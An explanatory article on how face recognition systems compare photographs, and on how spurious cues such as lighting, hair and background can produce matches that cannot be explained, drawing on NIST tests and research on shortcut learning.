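# Spurious correlations in face recognition and the difficulty of explaining its errors

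## How does a face recognition system decide that two photographs show the same person?

Face recognition systems automatically compare photographs of faces to establish identity. Phones use them to unlock, border agencies to check travellers against their passports, and police forces to search collections of booking photographs. Current systems use deep neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose internal settings developers adjust using many labelled photographs. The network learns to use whatever in those photographs helps tell people apart, because developers don't specify which facial features it should compare. This can include the lighting in a particular studio, a background, or a haircut that somebody wore for one season. The link between such a cue and a person's identity is a spurious correlation when it results from circumstance or from how people took or collected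 the images, rather than from the face. If a system then wrongly matches two strangers because of such a cue, it outputs only a score and a match decision, which don't show why it made the error.

### From photograph to score

To compare a passport photograph with a picture from an airport camera, a face recognition system detects and aligns the face in each image, extracts a numerical code from each face, and compares the two codes. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes these steps. Grother is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of these systems.

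A separate, smaller network first detects the face in each photograph and marks five landmarks on it: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until those points lie close to standard positions, and cuts out a small rectangle around them. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used a rectangle of 112 by 96 pixels; 112 by 112 is now the common size.

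Cropping the photograph around the face removes most of the background, so a wall, a flag or a second person standing a metre away will normally not reach the recognition network. *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (2026), a study of how small a face image can get, counts the crop as its first large reduction in file size for this reason.

The network receives more than the eyes, nose and mouth. In the standard crop described in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026), the distance between the eyes is about 31% of the width, or 35 of 112 pixels. This leaves room for the whole face and a margin around it, including the hairline, ears and jaw. Because a face is roughly oval and the crop is not, some background usually remains at the corners. The same study tested tighter crops on four recognition networks, and accuracy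 fell with each tighter crop. The result doesn't show why. The networks may use features near the edge of the crop, either lasting ones such as the shape of the jaw or more changeable ones such as a fringe. Networks trained only on the standard crop may also do worse on any unfamiliar framing.

Cropping also does not remove properties that are spread over the face itself, such as the colour and direction of the light, blur, and the blocky traces of file compression. Enlarging a tiny face to 112 by 112 pixels does not restore the missing detail. Grother gives a case where this leads to a wrong match. A face image of only 32 by 24 pixels produced a high score when compared with a larger image of a different person.

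The recognition network now turns each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as the code for that photograph. In the usual set-up, which *Coarse-to-Fine* (2023) follows in its face experiments, the list has 512 entries. One can think of it as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. Only the arrow's direction counts, and the similarity score of two photographs is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

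$$\cos\theta = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Here $x \cdot y$ is the number we get by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$ drawn as an arrow. The score is 1 when the two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

For example, in three dimensions, the passport photograph might have the embedding a = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the airport picture b = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a photograph of another traveller c = (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so dividing by the lengths doesn't change the score. For a and b the score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For a and c it is 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48, about 61 degrees. The system declares a match if the score is at or above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts a and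 b as the same person and rejects a and c.

In the final step, the system compares only the vectors a and c that it computed from the photographs. If these had been close because both pictures were blurred in the same way, the score would look the same as one produced by a shared bone structure.

### Where to put the threshold

In the example, a threshold of 0.5 happens to give the right answer twice. At 0.45, the system would also match a and c, who are different people, and at 0.97 it would reject the traveller holding a valid passport.

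To measure this on a larger scale, testers collect genuine pairs (two images of the same person) and impostor pairs (images of two different people; no deceit need be involved). The false match rate is the share of impostor pairs that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of genuine pairs that it wrongly rejects. Suppose five genuine pairs score 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52 and 0.38, and five impostor pairs score 0.44, 0.31, 0.17, 0.08 and −0.05. These are invented numbers, but the pattern is the usual one:

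| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 60% |

No threshold brings both error rates to zero, because the weakest genuine pair scores below the strongest impostor pair. A better network pushes the two groups of scores further apart, but moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Where to set it is a policy choice that Grother assigns to the system's owner. Apple, for example, reports a false match rate of about one in a million for unlocking a phone.

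Thresholds in real use can be much lower than 0.5. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, ran three recognition networks on 200,000 pairs of press and web photographs. For the network AdaFace, a threshold of 0.19 held false matches to 0.1% and a threshold of 0.23 held them to 0.01%. A cosine of 0.23, an angle of nearly 77 degrees, is far from chance because two random vectors in 512 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, with cosines that rarely fall outside the range from -0.1 to 0.1. With thresholds this low, a cue can matter without dominating the embedding, since adding a few hundredths to the cosine can push photographs of two different people over the threshold.

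A similarity score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores that the same algorithm gives to impostor pairs (photographs of two different people), so scores from different products cannot be compared directly. Grother lists the scores that four commercial algorithms gave to two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Idemia's 2024 algorithm gave 6803.72 and Paravision's 2025 algorithm gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, at a level that fewer than one in two million impostor pairs would reach. NEC's 2014 algorithm gave 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score but did not count as a match.

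A single published false match rate is an average over the impostor pairs the tester chose, and the rate can differ widely between groups. At a threshold that gave an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, one algorithm in Grother's slides wrongly accepted about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 who were born in Poland, and about 1 in 1,550 pairs of men of that age born in Ghana. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names under-representation of a group in the training images as one possible cause of such gaps.

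### What the training rewards

The directions of the arrows come from training. Developers gather many photographs of many people, label each with the person's identity, and adjust the network step by step so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. Wang and colleagues worked with one set of 0.49 million images of 10,575 people and a larger one of about 5 million images of more than 90,000. Their loss is still in use: Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Better, and the Best*, trained with it eight years later, at the same settings. It reads

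$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{A_i}{A_i+B_i}$$

with

$$A_i = e^{s(\cos\theta_{y_i,i}-m)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad B_i = \sum_{j\neq y_i}e^{s\cos\theta_{j,i}}$$

N is the number of training images, and $y_i$ is the identity label of image i. The network learns a reference arrow for each person j in the training set, and $\theta_{j,i}$ is the angle between that arrow and the embedding of image i. $A_i$ grows as the embedding gets closer to the correct person's arrow, and $B_i$ adds up how close it is to everyone else's. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, when the embedding is much closer to the correct person's arrow than to any other. The scale s, which Wang and colleagues set to 64, magnifies small differences in cosine. They also subtract a margin m, set to 0.35, from the correct person's cosine, which lowers $A_i$.

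Suppose there are only two people, and an image has a cosine of 0.60 with its own person and 0.30 with the other. Without a margin, the loss is practically zero because the image is already closer to its own person, so training would leave it alone. With a margin of 0.35, the 0.60 counts as 0.25, which is less than 0.30, and the loss is about 3.2. Training therefore keeps pulling the image towards its own person, and at a cosine of 0.70 the loss has dropped to 0.04. This produces tight clusters with gaps between them, which a threshold requires. When Wang and colleagues varied the margin m, the network without a margin did worst, accuracy levelled off at m = 0.35, and training failed to converge beyond 0.45.

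The loss formula contains only labels, angles and two constants, with no term for a nose, a background or any pixel. A newsreader's training photographs might nearly all come from one studio with bluish light. If the network encodes the tint, those photographs move closer together and away from other people's, and the loss falls just as it would if the network had encoded the shape of the newsreader's mouth. Developers can make the network less likely to use particular cues by altering the training images. For instance, Wang and colleagues added mirror images, which pushes the network to treat left and right alike but doesn't stop it from using the tint.

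A network does not necessarily use every available cue. Dias and colleagues distinguished same-person pairs from different-person pairs with about 80% accuracy using only hair labels, such as "bald", "bangs" or "gray hair", and no images. Their result shows that hair can serve as a shortcut in a common kind of face data. Whether a given network's embeddings contain information about hair, and whether its decisions depend on that information, are separate questions that each need their own evidence.

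After training, the system no longer needs the reference arrows. It keeps the network and applies it to people who were not in the training data. Wang and colleagues, for example, removed everyone who appeared in their tests from their training data. The network encodes photographs of travellers and suspects using the same features, useful or spurious, that it learned from the newsreaders and film stars in its training set.

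### One-to-one and one-to-many

The passport check is verification, or one-to-one comparison, in which the system tests the traveller's claimed identity against one reference photograph. In identification, or one-to-many search, an operator submits a photograph (the probe) without claiming who it shows, and the system looks for the same person in a gallery of enrolled photographs. Many systems compare the probe with every gallery image in turn and sort the scores, though NIST notes that some algorithms work differently.

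Grother describes two ways to run such a search. The system can return only the candidates who score above a threshold, which may be nobody. Or it can return a fixed number of the best-scoring candidates, say eight, for a human to review, whether or not the person is in the gallery. A larger gallery makes it more likely that some stranger will score high.

Identification has its own two error rates. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to find them, and the false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return someone.

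### How accurate the leading systems are

On good photographs, very. The trade publication Biometric Update reported NIST's October and November 2026 verification results in Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*. The lowest miss rates were these:

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Lowest false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
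| Two booking photographs | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% |
| Self-service kiosk images | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.72% |

In the last row, for kiosks, the best algorithm misses more than 26 times as many genuine pairs as the best one does on visa photographs. People at kiosks may look away from the camera, and the light varies. These figures are for the best algorithms, and many others do worse. From 30 November 2026 NIST requires new entrants to its identification test to show a false non-match rate of 2.5% or less on the visa-and-border comparison. Roughly three in ten of the algorithms with a result on that comparison fall short, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

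Algorithms are similarly accurate at identifying people in booking photographs. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, in Biometric Update, explains that NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that at most 0.3% of searches for people who are not in the gallery return a candidate. At that setting, the best algorithms miss about 0.05% of the people they should find in a gallery of 1.6 million. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten recent algorithms. A search using a 2014 photograph, with his head turned 90 degrees, still returned the portrait first, with a high score. Grother lists very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injury as the remaining sources of error.

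That list mostly concerns missed matches. NIST holds that false matches arise mainly because two faces are anatomically similar, as those of twins and siblings often are, and that they occur even with pristine images. It adds that image artefacts such as reflections or eyeglasses can in principle cause them too, in ways specific to particular algorithms. The published rates cannot show how often that happens, because NIST tests the algorithms as black boxes and counts each false match as one error, whether the two people look alike or have the same glare on their glasses.

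## When is a cue a shortcut rather than part of a person's appearance?

If a system matches two strangers because the same glare falls on their glasses, most people would agree that it matched them for the wrong reason. People may disagree about a match based on both strangers having a full beard, since a beard is at least part of how someone looks. We need a definition of a wrong reason to sort such cases.

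### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, give one in a survey of models that reach correct answers by unintended means. They start with a set of features $F$, which can be anything from a single pixel to "has a beard". A task uses some of these, the inputs $F_{\text{input}}$, to predict others, the targets $F_{\text{target}}$. For an input feature $f_i$ and a target feature $f_j$, the number $c(f_i, f_j)$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the two go together in the data. Whoever sets the task regards only some inputs as a proper basis for solving it, and these form the set $F_{\text{relevant}}$. The correlation $c(f_i, f_j)$ is spurious when

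$$f_i \notin F_{\text{relevant}} \quad\text{and}\quad f_j \in F_{\text{target}}$$

A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. So a model can be trained on a dataset with many spurious correlations and still take no shortcuts.

In face recognition training, the target is the identity label, and the bluish studio light in the newsreader's photographs is an input feature outside $F_{\text{relevant}}$. In use, the system compares pairs of photographs, so the correlation becomes a more general one between the feature "both photographs have the same tint" and the target "both show the same person".

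Spurious correlations have two origins. Steinmann and colleagues write $P_{\text{gt}}(x)$ for the distribution of observations in the world and $P(x)$ for the distorted version from which a dataset is drawn. A world-induced correlation already exists in $P_{\text{gt}}$. In their example, a model should tell waterbirds from landbirds by looking at the bird. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a perfect sample of bird photographs would link them to watery backgrounds. A sampling-induced correlation comes from the difference between $P$ and $P_{\text{gt}}$, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

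If a chef wears a white hat all day, the link between the chef and the hat is world-induced. The newsreader shops and goes on holiday in ordinary light, and is linked to bluish light because somebody collected the photographs from a broadcaster's website. A more varied collection would weaken that link, but it would have less effect on the chef's link to the hat.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) defines a spurious correlation differently, as an association between a label and an attribute that does not predict the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that this leaves out attributes that predict the label perfectly. If all of the newsreader's training photographs had the tint and nobody else's did, the tint would identify the newsreader without error in that dataset, but it would still be the wrong basis for recognising a face. The objection seems right, and it means that we can't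 judge whether a correlation is spurious from its strength.

Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if somebody wants to sort birds by habitat, the background is relevant and the plumage is spurious. Likewise, software that groups a wedding photographer's files by room should use the lighting and ignore the faces.

### Why an ordinary benchmark can miss a shortcut

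The training loss does not distinguish relevant features from spurious ones. According to Steinmann and colleagues, a model tends to rely on a spurious feature over the relevant one when the spurious feature is easier to learn or less noisy. A colour tint could well be both, compared with the shape of a mouth, which changes with every expression.

Testing on new images often fails to reveal a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a toy experiment. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, because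 it had learned the positions and not the shapes. At least three rules solve the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller), and all three get the same score on a test set with the same regularities.

Testing on people who are absent from the training data, as Wang and colleagues did, catches a network that has only memorised its training faces or linked a particular tint to a particular newsreader. But a network may have learned more generally that photographs with the same lighting tend to show the same person. If the test photographs come from the web in the same way as the training photographs, that rule will also hold for the new people and raise the network's test score.

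A better test breaks the regularity on purpose. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, built two such tests from police booking photographs. In the first, each genuine pair shows one man clean-shaven and then with a full beard, while each impostor pair shows two different men with full beards. In the second, each genuine pair combines a dark and a bright photograph of one person, and each impostor pair shows two people who are both dark or both bright in the picture. They ran 15 networks, all trained on photographs from the web:

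| Test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark of web photographs | 99.8% |
| Booking photographs, beard set against identity | 92.6% |
| Booking photographs, brightness set against identity | 82.8% |

The unfamiliar source of the images does not explain the drop, because the same networks reached about 99.8% on randomly chosen pairs of booking photographs. But we can't attribute the whole 17-point drop in the last row to brightness. Wu and colleagues also used a face recognition model to select the hardest of those pairs, so the test includes unusually similar strangers as well as difficult lighting. Their results do show that networks scoring 99.8% on random pairs can do much worse on harder ones.

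### Six hard cases

The beard test raises a problem for the definition, because it is unclear whether a beard belongs in $F_{\text{relevant}}$. Researchers rarely settle such questions with a formal criterion. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% used a causal definition of spuriousness. Much more common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it failed to generalise to new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%) or was unlike what a human would use (18%). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

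For faces, the most useful criteria seem to be whether the cue belongs to the face, whether it is stable over time, and whether it still works where the system is used.

International standards support the first. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2017) defines a biometric characteristic as a biological and behavioural characteristic of an individual from which a system can extract distinguishing and repeatable features. Its examples include facial topography and facial skin texture. A wall or a lamp is clearly not a characteristic of an individual, but where the face ends is a matter of convention. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Facial Image Comparison Feature List for Morphological Analysis*, which forensic examiners use, generally counts the head and neck as part of the "face".

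Stability is also an old requirement. Jain's *Biometric Recognition* (2005) calls it permanence and requires a biometric trait to be sufficiently invariant over time. OSAC's *Physical Stability of Facial Features of Adults* (2021), a US forensic standards committee's guide for examiners, rates the stability of features as high, medium or low. The distance between the inner corners of the eyes is rated high on every count, while hair is rated low even for periods of five years or less. Where facial hair grows and how densely is rated high over short periods, but the rating falls to low for deliberate changes such as shaving. Scars are rated medium once they have healed, and low if the person tries to hide them. These ratings mostly record the consensus of practitioners, because the scientific literature is thin. ASTM's list has since replaced the guide on the committee's registry, according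 to NIST's *OSAC 2020-S-0002 Physical Stability of Facial Features of Adults*.

The third criterion depends on the conditions in which the system is used after training. Bell and Wang note that no correlation holds under all possible conditions, so saying that a cue "generalises" means little without saying where. The table below assumes the system is used at a passport gate, where the reference photograph may be several years old.

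| Cue | Belongs to the face? | Stable over years? | Works at the gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall behind the sitter | No | Only if the person keeps sitting there | No |
| Lamp | No | Only within one studio | No |
| Hairstyle kept for years | Yes, if the head counts | For this person, so far | Until the next haircut |
| Beard | Yes | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| Glasses | No | Often | Only if worn in both pictures |
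| Scar | Yes | Fairly, once healed | Yes, if older than the passport photograph |

The criteria give the same answer for the lamp and more or less the same answer for the scar. They conflict over the beard, which is part of the face but may be shaved off tomorrow. They also conflict over the glasses, since a person may wear them for 20 years even though they aren't part of the face. Jain classifies lighting as a change in the environment and facial hair as a change in the trait itself, but he would like a system's features to be relatively unaffected by both.

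Suppose a company's staff log in by face from fixed desks. Each person has the same wall behind them every morning, so a network that uses the wall will reject fewer legitimate users. But it will also be more likely to admit anyone who sits at a colleague's desk. A cue works only if it links photographs of the same person and also separates that person from the likely impostors in that setting.

Stability alone isn't enough. Jain lists distinctiveness as a separate requirement, and many people keep short dark hair all their lives. Such hair may be legitimate as weak evidence, but a network that gives it a lot of weight will confuse strangers. Whether hair, beards and glasses count as shortcuts depends on what the system is used for, whereas the wall and the lamp are spurious in nearly any system meant to recognise people. A fringe may be reasonable evidence for sorting one evening's party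 photographs, but a poor basis for searching booking photographs from ten years ago. How strongly these features affect real scores has to be measured.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Someone who suspects a shortcut may be making any of three claims. The first is that the dataset permits the shortcut, meaning that the cue correlates with identity in the images. The second is that the embedding contains the cue, so that one could predict the lighting, for example, from its 512 numbers alone. The third is that the decision depends on the cue, so that changing the cue would have changed the decision.

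A network doesn't necessarily use a shortcut that is available in its data, as the hair labels of Dias and colleagues illustrated. Whether it does depends partly on its design. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a convolutional network, which processes a pattern in the same way wherever it appears in the picture, could not have learned to classify the same stars and moons by position.

To test the second claim, researchers usually train a probe classifier, a simple model that tries to read one property out of the embedding. If it succeeds, the property is there. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, prove that this doesn't establish the third claim. They say that a classifier $f$ uses a property $M$ of its input $O$ if, for some pair of values $m_1$ and $m_2$,

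$$P(f(O) \mid do(M = m_1)) \neq P(f(O) \mid do(M = m_2))$$

Here $do(M = m_1)$ means intervening to set the property to $m_1$, rather than selecting images that already have it. Suppose a network's internal code consists of two independent numbers, $M$ and $Z$, and the classifier's output depends only on whether $Z$ is positive. A probe can then recover $M$ perfectly, even though changing $M$ never changes the output.

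A failed probe is not conclusive either. In another of their examples, the code stores only $M^2$, where $M$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The size of $M$ can be recovered from the code, but a probe trained to predict $M$ itself can do no better than always predicting zero.

Real networks show the same gap. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a network to count shapes in a picture. The network updates a summary vector, which is a list of numbers, at each layer and uses the final version to produce its answer. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from this vector with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing the vector with one from a picture with a different count didn't change the answer. The swap changed the answer only in the final layers. Swapping the vectors that represent individual shapes did change the answer in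 the middle layers, although probes could read the count from them only poorly.

Unlike those middle layers, a face embedding is the network's final output, and the cosine uses all 512 of its numbers, so a cue that shifts them will usually shift the score too. But the shift in the score may be a thousandth or a tenth, and a successful probe doesn't measure its size. Supporting the third claim requires changing the cue, for example by editing the image, and checking whether the score crosses the threshold.

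### A score with two parts

An invented model shows how the three claims fit together. Let $I$ be the similarity of two faces and $C$ the similarity of the conditions in which the camera captured them, with 1 for identical conditions and 0 for unrelated ones. The score is

$$S = 0.8\,I + 0.2\,C$$

and the system declares a match at 0.40 or above. None of these numbers come from a real system. Take two strangers who look somewhat alike, with $I = 0.30$, and two photographs of one person several years apart, with $I = 0.48$.

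| Pair | Conditions | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strangers | Identical | 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.44 | False match |
| Two strangers | Unrelated | 0.24 + 0 = 0.24 | Correct rejection |
| One person | Identical | 0.384 + 0.20 = 0.584 | Correct match |
| One person | Unrelated | 0.384 + 0 = 0.384 | False non-match |

The strangers photographed in the same studio score higher than the one person photographed in two different places. A pair needs a face similarity of only 0.25 to pass the threshold when the conditions are identical, compared with 0.50 when they are unrelated.

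If a benchmark took each person's photographs from one session and different people's from different sessions, it would contain only the two middle rows of the table, and the system would make no mistakes. The capture conditions would even appear to help. A system that ignored them would score these pairs at 0.48 and 0.30, a gap of 0.18, whereas this one scores them at 0.584 and 0.24, a gap of 0.344. Training on such data would reward the shortcut because it widens this gap. The errors in the first and last rows appear only when someone chooses pairs whose capture conditions are misleading about identity, as Wu and colleagues did with brightness.

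The false match is an opaque error, a wrong decision whose cause can't be determined from the system's output. An operator sees a score of 0.44 and the word "match". Two strangers with a face similarity of 0.55, photographed in unrelated conditions, would also score 0.44, as would a pair with a face similarity of 0.425 whose conditions were half alike. The strangers at 0.55 look alike, and new photographs in different light would match again. For the original pair, new photographs in unrelated light would lower the score to 0.24. The operator can't tell which situation applies, and raising the threshold to 0.45 would remove both false matches without revealing their different causes. It would also reject more genuine pairs, since those photographed in unrelated conditions would now need a face similarity of about 0.56.

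The shared conditions added 0.20 and the faces 0.24, so neither alone would have reached the 0.40 needed for a match. The match would not have happened without the shared conditions, but it would be imprecise to say that the lighting caused it, even when the two parts are known. In a real network, nobody can see the two parts separately, because training mixes all useful information into the same 512 numbers.

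## Can people be told apart by the background of their photographs?

Since the 1990s, researchers have tested how much the surroundings of a face reveal by removing the face or replacing it with somebody else's. They began because they suspected that some recognisers of the time mostly compared hair and collars.

### Early recognisers followed the hair and shoulders

Many face recognisers of the 1990s treated a photograph as one long list of pixel values. A popular method first used principal component analysis to find the directions in which a collection of images varies most, and described each image by a few numbers along those directions. It then used linear discriminant analysis to combine these numbers so that different people lay far apart and photographs of one person lay close together. Neither step distinguishes the face from the rest of the photograph, so a dark jacket counts as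 much as a nose if it separates people equally well.

Liao, Han and Yu (1997), in *Face + Hair + Shoulders + Background ≠ Face*, tested two recognisers that used discriminant analysis. They pasted the face from one person's photograph into a photograph of another person and searched a database with the composite. Both recognisers returned matches for the hair, shoulders and background rather than for the pasted face.

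Chen, Liao and colleagues (2001), in *Why recognition in a statistics-based face recognition system should be based on …*, turned this into a formal test of the two-step recipe. They filmed 90 people in controlled light with the head in three positions and kept 30 frames of each person. For every two people k and l, they then made composites with the eyes, nose and mouth of l inside the hair, shoulders and background of k. The recogniser turned each image into 15 numbers. Let $X^k$ and $X^l$ be the codes of the two people's real photographs and $Y$ the codes of the composites. The test quantity is

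$$d = D(X^k, Y) - D(X^l, Y)$$

where $D$ is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is small when two clouds of points overlap. If $d$ is positive, the composites lie closer to the person whose face they show. If it is negative, they lie closer to the person who supplied everything else.

Each person took part in 89 such comparisons. For most of the 90 people, $d$ was negative every time, and for the few others it was positive in less than 5% of cases. Because Chen and colleagues changed the picture and measured the effect on the codes, this is evidence that the recogniser depended on the surroundings, and not only that the surroundings were informative. They suggest as a reason that the surroundings may have filled more pixels than the face. The way they collected the images probably contributed too, because all frames of a person came from the same short recordings and showed nearly the same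 hair and clothes.

Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Belhumeur and others in which a recogniser was much more accurate on pictures of the full head with some background than on close crops of the face. But when the background or hairstyle varied, it was less accurate on the full pictures than on the close crops.

### Identifying people from a blank piece of wall

In *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance of Face Recognition Methods*, Shamir (2008) cut a small rectangle containing no face or hair from every photograph in several widely used face datasets, then tried to identify the person from the rectangle alone.

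Shamir's software described each rectangle with 2,633 numbers measuring properties such as texture, contrast and edges. It gave more weight to the numbers that best separated people in the training images, and assigned each test rectangle to the person with the most similar training rectangle. For most datasets, he trained it on 80% of each person's images and tested it on the remaining 20%. The accuracies are averages over 50 random splits.

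| Dataset | People | Rectangle (pixels) | Accuracy by chance | Accuracy from the rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORL | 40 | 20 × 20, bottom right | 2.5% | 78.8% |
| JAFFE | 10 | 25 × 200, top left | 10% | 94% |
| Indian Face Dataset, women | 22 | 42 × 80, top left | 4.5% | 73% |
| Indian Face Dataset, men | 39 | 42 × 80, top left | 2.6% | 58% |
| Essex | 100 | 42 × 100, top left | 1% | 97% |
| Yale B | 10 | 100 × 300, top left | 10% | 99% |
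| Colour FERET | 994 | 100 × 100, top left | 0.1% | 13.5% |

Two of the high figures have ordinary explanations. The ORL rectangles usually contained a bit of clothing. Each person in the Essex dataset had a different background, chosen to test methods for separating faces from backgrounds.

The other results are stranger, because the rectangles in JAFFE and the Indian dataset look blank, and the objects visible behind the sitter in Yale B seem to be the same for all ten people. The lowest accuracy in the table is 13.5%, for colour FERET, a large collection made with US government funding, but this is still more than 130 times the chance level and comes from 2.5% of the picture's area. When Shamir used only the first ten people in that dataset, accuracy rose to about 61%, against 10% by chance. Adding people makes the task harder because there are more walls that look nearly alike.

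Shamir attributes such results to artefacts of how the images were made, and notes that software picks up small changes in illumination, position or focus that people cannot see. These changes correlate with identity when each person sits for all their photographs in one session. Suppose the brightness of a wall, on a scale from 0 to 255, averages 201.3, 201.5 and 201.4 in three photographs of one sitter. The next sitter comes an hour later, when the sun has moved, and the averages are 203.1, 202.9 and 203.0. Nobody would see the difference, but a rule that picks the most similar training image would get all six right, because the wall's brightness identifies the session and each session has only one sitter.

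The random split makes it easy to identify people by background, because it puts photographs from the same session into both the training and test sets. Yale B has 576 images of each person, so each test image could resemble any of about 460 training images of the same person. The correlation between background and identity is sampling-induced. Shamir suggests that future datasets include photographs of each person taken on different days.

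These experiments show that a classifier can tell people in these datasets apart by the background, but not that any particular face recogniser did so, since Shamir trained his own classifier on the rectangles and never gave it a face. A recogniser tested on JAFFE in those years may have ignored the background completely. But cropping to the face, as Chen and colleagues recommended, doesn't rule out the problem. The light that makes the wall slightly brighter in one session also falls on the sitter's face, so Shamir argues that even results on cropped faces may be too high.

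### Can the background's contribution be subtracted?

Shamir proposes a correction for published accuracy figures:

$$P = C - \left(B - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

$C$ is a method's accuracy on the face areas, $B$ is the accuracy from background areas of similar size, $N$ is the number of people, and $P$ is meant to be the method's actual accuracy. The bracket is the amount by which accuracy from the background exceeds chance.

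If a method reaches 95% on ORL and $B$ is the 78.8% from the table, the formula gives a real accuracy of 0.95 − (0.788 − 0.025) = 0.187, or 18.7%. For a method that reaches 70%, it gives −6.3%, but an accuracy can't be negative.

The formula excludes every face that the background could have identified. It assumes that if the corner of a photograph identifies a person, the face does not, and there is no reason to expect this. An accurate recogniser that looked only at bone structure would lose the same 76.3 points, because $B$ is a property of the dataset and does not depend on the recogniser.

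A different assumption leads to a very different answer. Suppose a method succeeds whenever either the face or the background artefact is enough, and that the two succeed or fail independently. If $F$ is the accuracy from the face alone, then

$$C = 1 - (1 - F)(1 - B)$$

With the same numbers, 1 − F = 0.05 / 0.212 = 0.236, so F is about 76%. If the method never used the artefact, F is 95%. The two accuracies $C$ and $B$ are compatible with all of these values, so they don't determine how much the method relied on the background. A large $B$ is still a good reason to distrust a dataset. To measure the effect on a given recogniser, one would have to test it on photographs from different sessions, or change the background and see whether its answers change.

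### People also use the surroundings

The datasets in Shamir's table mostly came from photographers who took pictures of volunteers one after another. Labeled Faces in the Wild, the benchmark of web photographs on which modern networks reach 99.8% accuracy, is much more varied, so one might expect the surroundings to matter less.

Kumar, Berg and colleagues tested this with human judges in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (2009). They showed online workers 6,000 pairs of pictures from the benchmark and asked them whether each pair showed the same person and how sure they were. Ten people rated each pair, and the researchers averaged their answers.

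| What the judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original photographs | 99.20% |
| Only the face, with the rest blacked out | 97.53% |
| Everything except the face | 94.27% |

The judges, who could not see the faces, did far better than the 50% that guessing would give. Kumar and colleagues' best algorithm, which used only the face, reached 85.29% on the same benchmark.

Kumar and colleagues point to hair, the type of event (such as a sports match or a press conference), and the backgrounds that some people's photographs share, but their experiment doesn't separate these cues. The judges could also use general knowledge that a recogniser lacks. For example, someone who sees a tennis outfit in one picture and a racket in the other can reasonably guess that both show the same person. Still, the result shows that the pairs in this benchmark contain a great deal of information outside the face.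 The researchers concluded that algorithms should not use this information because it could inflate their accuracy.

The *LFWcrop Face Dataset* is a version of the LFW benchmark that keeps only a fixed square in the middle of each picture, about 11% of its area, to stop methods from using links between faces and backgrounds.

### Comparing a video with strangers in similar conditions

Wolf, Hassner and Maoz (2011), in *Face Recognition in Unconstrained Videos with Matched Background Similarity*, used the comparison step to deal with cues that remain on the face after cropping, such as dim light or motion blur. "Background" in their title means a large set of video frames of other people, used as a standard of comparison, rather than the scenery behind a face.

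To compare two videos, their method first finds the 250 frames in this set that most resemble the first video. These frames show other people, so the resemblance probably comes largely from pose, light or image quality. The method then trains a small classifier to separate the first video from these frames. Since both sides share the same poor light, the light does little to distinguish them, and the classifier has to rely on other differences. The method applies this classifier to the second video and records how confidently it assigns the frames to the first person. It then repeats the procedure with the videos swapped and averages the results.

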